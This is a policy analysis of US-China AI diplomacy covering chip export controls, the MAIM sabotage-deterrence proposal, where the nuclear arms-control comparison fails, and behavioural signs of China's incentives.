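American officials used to tell China that their missile defences were aimed at North Korea and Iran, but they cannot offer a similar reassurance about chip controls. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military use. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau says the November rule has the narrower purpose of stopping companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). This distinction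 will not matter much to a Chinese company that loses its computing power.

The United States has also loosened some of its export controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters must show, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply. This change is hard to reconcile with a settled policy of containment, but Washington can reverse it at any time, so China cannot base its plans on it.

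AsiaOne reports that Beijing already argues AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. The suspicion has some basis. BIS states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China. If a Chinese model malfunctioned while running on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia, a full warning through the new incident channel would alert the Treasury to a data centre it might want to shut down.

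So far, though, Beijing has not broken off AI talks. The rule took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two presidents still reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. In 2008 and 2024, China broke off nuclear talks over American arms for Taiwan. The contrast is probably the best evidence yet that China treats AI differently from nuclear weapons, but it is only one case. Xi was also hosting a large summit and had little to gain from a public quarrel, and it is unclear whether officials held the AI talks due that month.

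Near-equality in AI models probably makes China more willing to discuss testing, accidents and rules of conduct, because it can do so without exposing a weakness. It gives China little reason to accept limits on computing power, because it lags the United States in that area.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some Americans have tried to design a theory of stability for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name modelled on mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. The paper uses "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the White House's.

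They reason that a country that built superintelligence first might dominate all the others. Its rivals, fearing for their survival, would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, explains that they could do this by cyberattack, or even by bombing data centres and power supplies. If every government expects sabotage, none should gain by racing ahead. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that countries will be tempted to sabotage rivals' projects no matter what anyone recommends, and that stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence.

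The proposal differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it is certain. A country relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, when the evidence may be poor. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that leads to a better chatbot. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points to this difficulty in its title.

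A country might therefore attack on weak evidence. Suppose its leaders think that sabotage would work, and that domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as the conflict sabotage would start. They would do better to attack once they saw more than a 10% chance that the rival was about to succeed. The rival, knowing this, would want to hide its project or disable the attacker's weapons first. This is close to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that the nuclear model applies to AI.

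Chinese nuclear writings suggest how specialists in Beijing might respond. Under the 2008 joint glossary's definitions, a threat meant to stop a project already under way is compellence, not deterrence. Li Bin has long objected to Americans calling coercive threats defensive, and this would be a clear example. But sabotage would also give the trailing country a way to block the leader, which ought to appeal to China. The threat would be unequal, though, because China has a seventh of the American computing power and would lose a larger share of its total with each large data centre destroyed.

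IAPS restates the proposal as a chain of claims, starting with one about what China will expect. That first claim is uncertain. In public, Beijing complains about losing access to chips and calls for rules under the United Nations, but it has not said that an American superintelligence project would justify an attack. It might have such a policy without announcing it, though an unstated threat is a weak deterrent.

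With MAIM, as with nuclear weapons, Americans have taken a theory from their rivalry with Moscow and applied it to Beijing. But MAIM treats American vulnerability as the basis of stability from the start, which Washington has never done in its nuclear policy towards China. No American administration has adopted the idea. Trump wants to preserve the American lead in AI, and accepting MAIM would mean accepting that China could stop the United States from using that lead.

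### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike nuclear weapons, most AI belongs to companies rather than governments. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An American president who agreed to limit computing power would have to impose the limit on some of the country's richest companies. Logogram argues that Beijing does not fully control Chinese companies either, although it constrains them.

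Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers this obstacle real but often overstated. Many AI standards and tests are already public because the technology comes from commercial companies, so governments can refer to them in an agreement without revealing secrets. The centre also doubts that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement reached now would still apply to systems they were still adopting.

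Limits on AI are harder to accept than limits on nuclear weapons because AI has civilian uses. A country that gives up a warhead loses only military power, but the chips used to plan an attack can also run a hospital's software or a company's customer service. A cap on computing power would therefore limit the whole economy. China would see it as a limit on its chance to catch up commercially, since its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

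Negotiators would also struggle to decide what to count. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), match models three or four times as large. A treaty that counted parameters would miss that improvement. Counting chips would be more practical, and American regulators already use a formula to compare them, but better software can get more out of the same chips. Models can also spread in ways warheads cannot. AISI points out that once a developer has published a model, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

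The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI offers no secure second strike. Both sides know that a submarine that survives an attack can destroy the attacker's cities, whereas a surviving data centre does not by itself threaten comparable harm. In an extreme crisis, each country would still rely on its nuclear weapons to deter the other, so American progress in AI could worsen China's long-standing nuclear weakness. If AI helped the United States find China's mobile missiles and submarines, Beijing would have another reason to build warheads, and it would find Washington's assurances about AI as hard to believe as those about missile defence.

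### What to watch in Chinese behaviour

Statements will not settle the question, because Beijing can praise AI safety at no cost. The behaviour in the table would be more informative.

| Subject | If near-equality changes China's incentives | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | China joins regular practice messages and reports failures of its own | China leaves messages unanswered or uses the channel only to complain |
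| Testing before release | China compares test methods and results, including for models it has not published | China offers only what its companies have already made public |
| Chip controls | Safety talks continue as the controls tighten | China suspends the talks or demands an end to the controls first |
| Limits on computing power | China proposes a ceiling and a way to check it | China insists that the United States cut first, without giving a figure |
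| A wider gap in models | China becomes more secretive and less cooperative as it falls behind | China's conduct stays much the same |

Good relations with Washington could produce most of the cooperative behaviour, however close China is to the United States in AI. Talks that continued after a new arms sale to Taiwan would be better evidence that near-equality in AI had changed China's incentives than talks held while the two presidents were on friendly terms.

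The last row describes the clearest test. If the November rule slows Chinese developers as much as Moonshot expects, China could fall a year or more behind while remaining just as worried about accidents. If it then lost interest in the incident channel and in comparing tests, that would suggest its near-equal position had been part of the reason for its interest, though anger at the rule could also explain the change.
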